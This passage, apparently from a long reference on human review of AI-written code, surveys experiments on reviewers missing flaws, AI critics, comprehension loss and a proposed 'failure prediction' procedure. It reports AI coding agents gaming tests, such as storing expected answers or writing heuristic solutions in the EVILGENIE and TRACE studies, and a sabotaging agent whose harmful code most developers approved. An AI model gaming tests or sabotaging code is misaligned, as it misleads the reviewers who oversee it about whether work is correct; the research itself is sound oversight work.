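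The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, and the size of the increase can't be applied to current agents. The criticism doesn't change the fact that the students missed more flaws in one set of programs than in the other, whatever caused the difference. The finding about reviewers is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. It is that people who check code with a few simple tests are poor at rejecting code that has been fitted to simple tests.

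### Reviewing with an AI's comments in hand

One possible remedy is to give the reviewer an AI critic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to write comments on faults in code. They compared its reviews with reviews by contractors working alone and by contractors using the model.

The contractors came from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They reviewed ChatGPT's answers to programming requests and could run the code and look things up. They took a median of about 50 minutes per review, five times as long as Wen's students.

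The study focused mainly on seeded bugs. Other contractors added a subtle error to ChatGPT's code and recorded the change. They had access to an AI critic while doing this and were asked to confirm that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which should have made the bugs harder for AI reviewers in particular to find. The study also used natural bugs, which are easier to find because a person had already caught each one once.

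Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the seeded bugs than the contractors did working alone. McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews and thought they had missed more bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, then because they lacked some knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and then because the bugs were difficult. They note that other people could surely do better than these contractors.

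Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. The combined teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, which waste reviewers' time and can lead to unnecessary changes. But the contractors were scored on written critiques and didn't have to approve or reject the code, so the rate of invented bugs is only a rough equivalent of the false-alarm rate.

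A combined review can also catch a bug that the contractor never noticed. The form already contained CriticGPT's comments when the contractor opened it, and contractors often kept or deleted these but less often added their own. If CriticGPT had described the seeded bug, the contractor only had to leave that comment in place. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the team performed than of whether CriticGPT made people better at finding flaws.

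In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano and colleagues (2024) had 29 professional developers review several programs, with or without an AI-generated review to start from, and recorded over 50 hours of their work. The developers considered most of the AI's comments valid, and tended to concentrate on the places it had commented on and search less in the rest of the code. Those who started from the AI's review found a larger number of minor issues than those who worked alone, but not a larger number of serious ones.

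This pattern could occur with the basket change from the first section. Suppose an automatic review correctly points out that `total > 100` should be `total >= 100`, and the reviewer checks the line and asks for a fix. If the reviewer then stops without checking whether the checkout page ever calls the function, the automatic review has helped them catch one flaw but may have distracted them from another.

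*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes the experiment as showing that automatic reviews are counterproductive because people overlook problems elsewhere. That is somewhat stronger than the main result, which is that developers who had the AI's comments found as many serious issues as before, but no more. The comments could still do harm if an AI reviewer often missed the serious flaw in a change, because they would draw people's attention away from it.

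The two experiments are compatible. CriticGPT was trained to find the same kind of bugs that the researchers then tested it on, and the combined team got credit for whatever CriticGPT found. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment got little help with serious issues and searched less on their own. An AI review seems most useful when it is accurate and covers the whole change, but a reviewer usually can't tell from the comments what the AI failed to examine.

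*Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) studied developers supervising an agent that researchers had set up to sabotage a project. Of the 16 developers who saw a correct warning, 9 still approved the harmful code, 6 of them after little review, according to the newsletter article *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* by Research-Driven Engineering Leadership.

AI reviewers are now common enough to study in real projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Teams adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, a significantly lower share than for suggestions made by people. Many of the ignored suggestions may have been wrong or trivial, so the low figure doesn't show that people are dismissing good warnings. But it does mean we can't assume that a critic's success in an experiment will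 carry over into merged code.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

The maintainers in METR's study had much more relevant knowledge than any of the participants described so far, because they were judging changes to their own projects. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all widely used Python projects. Five AI models wrote the changes, which addressed 95 real issues. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

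METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. The maintainers knew that the changes had passed tests, but they couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks. METR also told them not to object to missing tests. For each rejection, they chose a main reason: the change failed to solve the issue or contained a bug, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

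Maintainers found all three kinds of problem in code that had passed the tests. Only the first two are flaws of the kind this reference covers, because a wordy function can still be correct. The mix of problems differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more of its passing changes to be functionally wrong. GPT-5's changes had more quality problems than those from the Anthropic models.

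METR also included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. It did not tell the maintainers which these were, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to correct for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, METR counted that as 50%, because 34 is half of 68. On average, the models scored 35 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the automatic tests before this correction, and 24 points lower after it.

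The maintainers rejected 32% of the human fixes, but these rejections weren't necessarily false alarms. A merged fix can have faults, and a project's standards may have changed since the merge. Maintainers judged about 85% of the human fixes to be at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches.

The study also gives no hit rate, because METR had no independent record of which passing changes were wrong. It does show that experts who know a change has passed the tests will still object to it at times, sometimes saying that it doesn't work. The changes were also small; the human fixes for the same benchmark averaged about 17 lines.

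### Labelling gamed code

None of these experiments asked people specifically to look for code written to satisfy a test. Researchers who build benchmarks of gamed code do ask people to look for it, because they need people to confirm the labels. These labellers know that gaming is likely, and often know what forms it takes, so they should do better than ordinary reviewers.

Deshpande and colleagues built the TRACE benchmark from records of coding sessions that an AI model made up, some with gaming and some without. Three engineers who use coding agents in their daily work read the records independently and labelled them. They judged whether each record was realistic, whether it contained gaming and of which type, and how hard the gaming was to detect. The records average about 26 messages, so the engineers could see the agent's intermediate steps, which a diff often leaves out.

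The engineers' agreement on whether a record contained gaming was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, and 0.82 on the type of gaming. Kappa measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 0.78 is good agreement. If two labellers each call half of the records gamed, it means that they agree on about 89% of them, compared with 50% by chance. Two informed readers would still differ on roughly one record in nine. The engineers put the average difficulty at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, based on how long detection took.

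Human reviewers accepted about 81% of the generated records into Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark. They rejected records more often when it was a matter of judgement whether the code was gamed. One such category is complexity gaming, where an agent restructures code to satisfy a complexity limit without improving it. Code that looks up its results in a table of expected answers is plainly gamed, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a function split into many small pieces is better organised or only scores better. Because Deshpande and colleagues removed the rejected records, the benchmark contains fewer of the cases that reviewers found doubtful, and people's performance on it would probably overstate how well they detect gamed code.

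*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) let real agents attempt 154 hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. Tests hidden from the agents, a check for edited test files, and AI judges flagged suspicious solutions. People then reviewed 27 solutions, including some that passed every test but that an AI judge had flagged as shortcuts.

The difficult cases were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, which use a real method on some inputs and guess on the rest. In one, the agent's program searched every possibility when the input was 3 or less and printed 0 for anything larger. The agent explained in a code comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0. Gabor and colleagues did not count such programs as reward hacking, since they could be the agent's best effort at a problem it couldn't solve, but recorded them as a separate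 kind of bad behaviour.

The measured rate of gaming depends heavily on whether heuristic solutions count. On the 145 problems with clear instructions, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 stored test answers in 2.1% of its solutions and wrote heuristic ones in 20.7%. A reviewer deciding whether to merge has to notice heuristic solutions whether or not they are classed as gaming. Tests may not help, since three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

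The hand review also can't show how often people miss gaming. It covered solutions that an automatic method had already picked out, and Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked the rest. They consider it unlikely that a gamed solution passed all the tests and also went undetected by the AI judges, but they assumed the solutions they did not read were legitimate.

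## Experiments on how well people understand code an AI wrote

Reviewers notice that code is wrong by comparing what it does with what it should do, so they have to both understand the code and know what the team wanted. For example, a reviewer may work out that `if total > 100` gives no discount on a basket of exactly 100, but the line will look wrong only if they expected a discount there.

Programmers who write a function by hand have to decide how it handles cases such as a value of exactly 100 or an empty basket, and they later remember at least some of those decisions. Programmers who accept an agent's version may never have thought about such cases, and people can't deliberately test a case that hasn't occurred to them. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fits this account, because in most of the failures the participant never tested a specific risk.

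People can understand a change and still miss its flaw, so the argument needs evidence both that people understand code less well when an AI writes it and that people who understand less catch fewer flaws. Most experiments have tested only the first claim.

### Learning a library with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do other work while waiting for something, such as a server's reply. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that runs alongside other functions and a program that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half could use a chat assistant that had access to their code and could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code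 and the ideas behind Trio.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01) is fairly large, but the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

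The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Anthropic attributes this to people who coded by hand running into more errors and learning from fixing them. The debugging result matters most for code review, because these questions test whether a person can find and explain a fault. But the faults involved a library that participants had first seen minutes earlier, and people answering a debugging question usually know there is a fault to find. The trial shows that the AI group learned less about Trio, but it didn't measure how many flaws they would miss in a codebase they already knew.

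Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
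| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two people in the top row worked almost exactly like the four who had the assistant write everything, except that they asked follow-up questions. If those questions caused the higher scores, a team could let an AI write its code and still understand it. The trial can't show whether they did, because the groups are tiny and people chose how to work, so those who asked more may have been more curious or more capable to begin with.

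### Understanding a program one has just built

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 computer science students on a particular program they had just produced, rather than on a library. The students had 50 minutes to build a browser version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. The researchers randomly gave them one of two AI tools, either a coding agent that edited their files or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Students with the chatbot had to write or adapt the code themselves.

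The students then took an unannounced quiz of 12 questions about their own code, which they could no longer see except for the snippets in the questions. An AI model generated the questions from each student's program, and the researchers checked samples of them.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
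| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged over the four types of question, the agent group scored about 67% and the chatbot group about 84%. Students who had used the agent did little better than a coin toss at recognising their own code. This matters little for review, since a reviewer has the diff on screen and doesn't need to remember it. The question about a code snippet's purpose is more relevant, because the students could see the snippet. The agent group still got it wrong more often than the chatbot group (p = 0.004).

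The groups did about equally well on the question about changes, which comes closest to what a reviewer does. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves without learning its code. The sample is also so small that the result is compatible with a real gap of about 16 points in either direction.

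Agent users could accept the proposed edits file by file, accept them all at once, or type the next request, which accepted them automatically. The seven students who at some point accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, the 20 who clicked "accept all" averaged 66%, and the six who let edits through automatically averaged 62%. These groups overlap because many students used more than one method. The students who accepted edits file by file had also scored 71% on a web-programming quiz before the experiment, compared with 60% for those who let edits through automatically. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for quiz scores, but they call the analysis exploratory. Even the students who accepted edits file by file averaged less than the chatbot group.

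Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help. Despite its lower quiz scores, the agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher on this task, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues think two effects cancelled out, because the agent group started with more complete code but understood it less. Their statistical model supports this, but it can't rule out that some other trait of the students explains both their quiz scores and their later work.

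### Working in an existing codebase

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) found no clear loss of understanding. They asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an unfamiliar sports web application of 3,818 lines, one without AI and one with GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it, and finished the first part of the work in about half the time. On questions about the application, they scored 7.27 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.86 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

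With 15 people, the experiment could have missed a difference of a point or two. Everyone also worked without Copilot first, so they knew the application better by the time they used it, which may have hidden a loss in comprehension. But they were also further into a session of nearly two hours, which may have lowered their scores. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports that Alakmeh and colleagues also found no major difference in comprehension, in their case among 21 people.

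The two student experiments may disagree because their questions covered different code. Balepur and colleagues asked about code that the agent or the student had just written. Qiao and colleagues asked mostly about the existing application, which neither the student nor Copilot had written, such as how three of its functions work together. An assistant could leave people with a poor understanding of the code it adds but have little effect on how well they understand the rest. But neither experiment found a reliable difference on questions about what would happen if someone changed or removed a piece of code.

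The experiments also found that people who did more with the code tended to understand it better. In the Copilot experiment, the eight students with higher comprehension scores switched from writing code to looking it over an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the seven with lower scores. The lower scorers spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, while the higher scorers spent 8%. As in the Trio trial, nobody assigned participants to work more actively, so this could simply be how stronger programmers behave.

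### Using AI to read code

A reviewer may also ask an AI to explain code that is already written. In the experiment by White and colleagues, the quiz was too easy to show whether this improved comprehension, but reaction times gave a rough indication of the students' effort. Students responded to a vibration 12.7% more slowly when reading with the AI than without it. They were still 6.9% slower during the following quiz, when the AI was no longer available.

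White and colleagues suggest that students who had relied on the AI formed a weaker mental model of the program and had to work harder to answer. This is plausible, but the students answered equally well whether or not they had relied on the AI, and the researchers acknowledge that higher mental effort can also be a sign of engagement. The students' own ratings of workload and difficulty did not reliably change, but with only 20 students, this is weak evidence that they failed to notice the extra effort.

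The students' comments about trust are more directly useful for code review. Several said they checked the AI's explanation against their own reading when the code was complex, but accepted it when the code looked simple. That saves time, but many of the flaws in the basket examples are in code that looks simple. The explanation "takes 10% off sums of 100 or more" would sound right to anyone who hadn't noticed the missing equals sign.

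### From understanding to finding flaws

These four experiments tested people who were writing code, learning a library or reading short exercises, and scored their understanding with quizzes. None gave reviewers someone else's AI-written change and counted the flaws they missed. Oertel and colleagues come closer to that test, because they measured understanding by planting bugs and asking people to find them.

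Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers, who worked on three short Java tasks such as calculating an invoice. Each person wrote one program by hand and one with an AI chat model, and both programs had to pass the researchers' tests. For the third task, they only read the description. The researchers did not yet mention that a search for bugs would follow. The experimenter then planted four bugs in each of the two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. A bug might be an off-by-one number, a reversed condition or a plus sign in place of a minus.

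| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Marks that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Average search time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Oertel and colleagues' main statistical test compared the time people took per bug found. People needed about 22% less time in the program they had written by hand than in the one they had written with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be negligible. The difference between the AI-assisted program and unseen code was much clearer. People needed 52% less time in the AI-assisted program, with an interval from about 40% to 62%.

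Reviewers are usually like the participants who searched code they had never seen before. An AI had written that code in two of the three tasks, and participants missed a third of the bugs even though they knew the code contained some. This suggests that whether the reviewer has worked on the code at all may matter more than whether its author wrote it by hand or with AI. Every program contained bugs, so the experiment could not measure how often people raise false alarms about sound programs, and the hit rates are probably higher than in ordinary review.

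Some of the authors' advantage came from memory. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the bugs they found in their handwritten program and 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted one. Memory helped because the experimenter planted the bugs after the programs were finished. A mistake the AI made while writing the program would have been part of the code the author remembered, so comparing the code with memory would not have revealed it. The experiment therefore probably overstates how well authors would catch an agent's own mistakes.

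The experiment also measured understanding and bug detection in the same people. Before they knew they would be searching for bugs, 33 participants rated how well they understood each of their two programs on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per bug found (p = 0.041, 95% interval 1% to 35%). This is weak evidence that understanding helps people find flaws. The ratings were self-reported, and the result covers only authors searching their own programs. The estimate also partly compares different people, so better programmers may have both rated their understanding higher and searched faster, although the analysis adjusted for self-reported skill.

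A stronger test would give reviewers a mix of flawed and sound changes written by an agent and score how well they understood each one. It would then check whether the same reviewer catches more flaws in the changes they understood better.

### Whether people know how little they understand

People who realize they haven't understood a change can ask for help or refuse to approve it, but the evidence is mixed on how well people can tell. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students' ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in their quiz scores. Students who had used the agent correctly reported understanding their code less well than the chatbot group did, but they still preferred the agent.

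Everyone Oertel and colleagues interviewed agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than code they write themselves. But when they rated their understanding of the two programs they had just finished, 18 of 33 gave both the same score, 12 rated the handwritten one higher and 3 rated the AI-assisted one higher. The tasks were short, so some of those 18 may really have understood both programs equally well. By contrast, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were usually confident even when their code still had a hidden defect.

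These results can all be true, because people can know which of two programs they understand better and still overestimate how well they understand both. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, about half of the participants gave their AI-assisted program the top rating for understanding, yet participants overall missed a fifth of the bugs planted in those programs. People can also have reason to believe code is correct without reading or understanding it, if they have seen every test pass. Ten of the participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

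One likely source of this misplaced confidence is the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, and then to explain step by step how the devices work. People's ratings fell after they tried to explain. They had known what the device looked like and what it was for, and had mistaken that for knowing how it worked.

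This could happen with code. A reviewer who reads in the summary that the function applies a 10% discount, and sees `total * 0.9` in the diff, may feel that the change is clear until someone asks what the function returns for a basket of exactly 100. Agents might strengthen the illusion because they usually supply a fluent summary and sensible names with the code, which make its purpose obvious even to a reader who hasn't followed the logic.

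This is still a conjecture about code review, because these experiments did not compare people's ratings before and after they tried to explain a change. If it is right, reviewers' confidence should be a better guide to how well they understand a change after they have tried to explain it or predict its output. That is one argument for requiring reviewers to try this before they approve a change.

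## Requiring reviewers to predict failures

Failure prediction requires reviewers to state, before approving a change, where it would break or what it will do on given inputs. In the strictest form, they do this before seeing the code. The rule is meant to address the main difficulty in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, which was knowing what to test. It could also help reviewers recognise a wrong result, because they have already written down the right answer.

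### The procedure

1. The reviewer reads the task, but not the diff or the agent's summary.
2. The reviewer writes down where a solution is likely to go wrong, chooses a few inputs that would reveal it, and works out what each should return.
3. The reviewer opens the diff and reads it.
4. The reviewer runs the inputs and compares the results with the predictions.

A mismatch between the reviewer's prediction and the code's behavior may mean that the code is wrong, the reviewer made a mistake, or the task was ambiguous. The reviewer has to find out which before approving the change. Making the prediction before reading the code matters because the code can influence it. Someone who reads `if total > 100` first may take that as the rule and expect a basket of exactly 100 to cost 100.

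In the basket example, the task requires 10% off when the sum is 100 or more. The reviewer suspects the code might get the boundary wrong or mishandle larger sums, and chooses three baskets. The table shows what four faulty versions of the function return.

| Basket | Prediction | Table of stored answers | Discount on each item of 100 or more | Flat 12 off sums over 100 | `>` instead of `>=` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
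| 60, 60 | 108 | No total | 120 | 108 | 108 |
| 60, 40 | 90 | No total | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 150, 50 | 180 | No total | 185 | 188 | 180 |

The gamed code fails on the first basket, as it would on almost any basket outside the two tests. But a reviewer who tested only a basket of two items at 60 would approve two wrong versions. The flat discount of 12 gives the right answer for that basket because the items add up to 120, as in one of the agent's tests, so trying more baskets with that total would not expose this error either.

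Two other flaws can go undetected in all three baskets. If the checkout page never calls the function, every prediction still comes true when the reviewer runs the function directly. To catch this, the reviewer has to predict what a customer will pay and try it at the checkout. A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the agent, and believes that the discount applies to each item, will predict 120 for the first basket and miss the error because the function returns 120.

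### Scoring the forecasts

Reviewers can also state how likely they think it is that a change is flawed. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far such forecasts are from what turns out to be true:

```
Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p − o)²
```

Here p is the forecast probability of a flaw, o is 1 if the change is flawed and 0 if it is sound, and N is the number of changes. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

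Suppose a reviewer gives four changes a 10%, 20%, 70% and 10% chance of being flawed, and the last two are flawed. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, and their average is about 0.24. Most of that comes from the last change, where the reviewer was confident and wrong.

A reviewer's forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, about a fifth of the changes given a 20% chance of a flaw turn out to have one. Good calibration doesn't require the reviewer to detect anything. Suppose again that 10 of 200 changes are flawed. A reviewer who knows this can give every change a 5% chance of a flaw without opening any of them. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.048, but they don't show which changes are flawed.

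The reviewer with a 60% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 25 of the 200 changes and is right about six. If this reviewer gives those 25 a 24% chance of a flaw and the rest a 2% chance, the forecasts are also well calibrated and the Brier score is 0.042. That is almost the same as the other reviewer's score, although this reviewer found six of the ten flaws and the other found none. Teams that use Brier scores therefore need to report hit rates too, and to compare each reviewer's score with the score from always forecasting the average.

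Reviewers also have to act on their forecasts. A reviewer who rejects a change only when a flaw seems more likely than not would approve all 25 of the suspicious changes. A company can't properly score forecasts for approved changes until it knows which of those changes were flawed, so the Brier score is mainly useful in experiments and in exercises with seeded flaws.

### Judging before seeing the AI's advice

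Failure prediction is a kind of cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think when they make a decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include using checklists and requiring doctors to consider an alternative before they accept a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first, which they could then revise.

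When the AI was wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its advice immediately and 27% for those in the three forcing conditions. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. It also reduced the share who copied the AI's wrong choice from 64% to 48%.

Across all questions, however, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without it. Participants probably did slightly worse when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than waiting.

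The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. On questions where the AI was wrong, the more motivated half got both the ingredient and the best substitute right 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. The less motivated half went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance, although both halves improved at picking the ingredient. The people who gained most also liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

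Experts may respond differently from online workers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions along with the image, and eight had to record their own answers first. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its conclusions immediately agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

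The radiologists who judged first were less influenced by the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On findings where experts usually agree, they were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group, and 94% accurate when it was right, compared with 96%. Overall accuracy was about the same (90% and 91%), and the experiment had too few radiologists to reliably detect differences this small.

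Judging first did not measurably add time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. This may be partly because people who judged first barely used the AI's advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 initial answers and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the AI. They rated the AI as useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

That stubbornness could be a problem in code review if reviewers cling to a mistaken prediction. But reviewers can run the code, whereas the radiologists could only compare the AI's opinion with their own. If a reviewer predicts 180 and the function returns 188, the reviewer can check the sum. The procedure should work best where the task determines the right answer, and less well where a mismatch only leads people to disagree about what the team wanted.

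### Telling reviewers what to look for

Two experiments come closer to code review, although the researchers wrote the code changes themselves rather than using an agent's. In the later one, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (*Less is More*, 2022) asked 150 developers to review a 160-line Java change for registering users. The change had two security flaws. It wrote users' email addresses and passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

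| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A short instruction greatly improved detection, and neither checklist reliably improved it further. The share of reviewers who found the MD5 flaw roughly tripled. Braz and colleagues write that reviewers were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio.

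Many of the remaining misses came from a lack of knowledge. One developer with a checklist considered MD5 and judged it a good choice. Requiring a prediction would not help such a reviewer much, because someone who thinks MD5 is safe has no reason to expect it to fail.

The instruction also correctly told reviewers which kind of flaw to look for. Under failure prediction, reviewers have to think of the risk themselves, which an earlier experiment suggests is much harder. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 developers a change to a system for managing employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the change contained an SQL injection flaw, a well-known weakness that lets attackers insert database commands into an input. For the other 66, the code failed to check a number, so users could benefit by entering a negative one.

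In an ordinary review, 52 of the 80 developers (65%) found the injection flaw and 14 of the 66 (21%) found the missing check. The researchers then told everyone that the change had a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. On the second look, 13 of 28 found the injection flaw, but only 7 of 52 found the missing check. The warning helped mainly when reviewers could recognise a familiar pattern.

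A reviewer who had to write down unusual inputs might have tried a negative number, but the experiment didn't test this. Developers who reviewed code more often, or who usually thought about security when writing it, were more likely to find the flaw in the first review. If they are also better at predicting failures, requiring predictions may help experienced reviewers most.

All the changes in both experiments were flawed, so we can't tell how many false alarms the instructions would cause on sound code. Neither experiment shows how much time the instructions added.

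### Imagining that the change has already failed

A premortem helps people think of risks by having a team imagine that its plan has failed and list the reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise. A reviewer could imagine that customers complained about the new discount a week after its release, and ask what went wrong. One possible answer is that large baskets were charged full price, which the reviewer could then test at the checkout.

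The idea draws on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, who found that people gave longer and more concrete explanations for an event when they were told it had definitely happened. But longer explanations aren't necessarily more accurate, and a reviewer could think of six plausible failures and still miss the one in the code.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these experiments had reviewers predict failures in a coding agent's changes. Qiao and colleagues, who ran the Copilot experiment, suggest a similar approach in which coding assistants ask programmers which files they expect to change before showing a solution, and ask them to predict a test's result before running it. They call these ideas "design hypotheses" that still need testing, and they mainly care whether people would understand the code better.

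A direct test of detection would use real agent-written changes, half of them sound and half containing bugs, misread requirements, unfinished work or gamed code. The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to three groups:

- One group reviews as usual.
- Another is asked to look hard for failures and gets extra time, but writes no predictions.
- The third predicts failures before opening the diff, with the same total time as the second group.

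The comparison between the second and third groups matters most because it would test whether any gain from failure prediction comes simply from reviewers spending longer or being more suspicious. Besides hits, false alarms and time, the researchers would record whether each reviewer's chosen inputs could have exposed the flaw, to check whether the predictions themselves caused any gain.

By the earlier calculation, detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60% to 75% would take about 29 reviewers per group, each reading ten flawed changes. If they also read ten sound changes, at ten minutes per change, each reviewer would need more than three hours, plus any extra time for predictions. To find out whether the habit of predicting failures helps people stay able to catch flaws, the researchers would have to test the same reviewers again months later, without requiring anyone to write predictions.

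### Objections

Reviewers may name only generic failures, such as "edge cases" or "bad input". To avoid this, a team can require each prediction to state an input and an expected result, such as "60 and 40 should cost 90" rather than "Check the boundary". Such predictions are testable but may still be irrelevant, since five of the participants who failed had tested the wrong specific risk. Examples of past failures in the same codebase might help reviewers predict more relevant failures.

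A more serious worry is that predictions narrow reviewers' attention. The change in the 2021 security experiment also contained an ordinary bug in how it handled an unusual case. In the first review, 76 of the 146 developers found this bug. When some of the developers looked again for a vulnerability, none reported the bug for the first time, and several who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the bug for the vulnerability. A reviewer who predicts a boundary error and finds one may likewise stop looking for other problems.

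The usual reply is that reviewers should predict more than one kind of failure and still read the whole diff after running their inputs. That is sensible, but it relies on reviewers continuing to search after they have found a problem. In the 2022 experiment, the instruction to look for security problems raised detection of both flaws, but both were security flaws, so the result doesn't show how the instruction affects detection of other kinds of bug. The proposed experiment could measure this by comparing how often reviewers catch flaws that none of their predictions covered.

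Reviewers may also start making predictions mechanically. Most changes that pass their tests are sound, so most predictions will come true, and a busy reviewer may start entering the same three inputs every time or ask an AI to supply them. The radiology experiment showed a possible sign of such fatigue. The gap between the two groups in how often they found the AI useful was under 10 percentage points for the first five images and as large as 30 for the last five. This change appeared after only 40 images, and none of these experiments followed people for months.

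Using the procedure selectively would help. Suppose it adds five minutes to each review and raises the hit rate from 60% to 75%. Over 200 changes with 10 flaws, a team would spend almost 17 extra hours to catch an average of 1.5 more flaws, or about 11 hours per flaw. That may be worthwhile for code that handles payments, but probably not for changes to a menu's wording. Buçinca and colleagues suggest reserving the most demanding forms of cognitive forcing for the few decisions where they are likely to help. Teams could also plant a flaw occasionally and show reviewers afterwards whether their inputs would have exposed it. Reviewers whose predictions have become automatic could then find out before they miss a real flaw.

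## Requiring reviewers to pass a comprehension check

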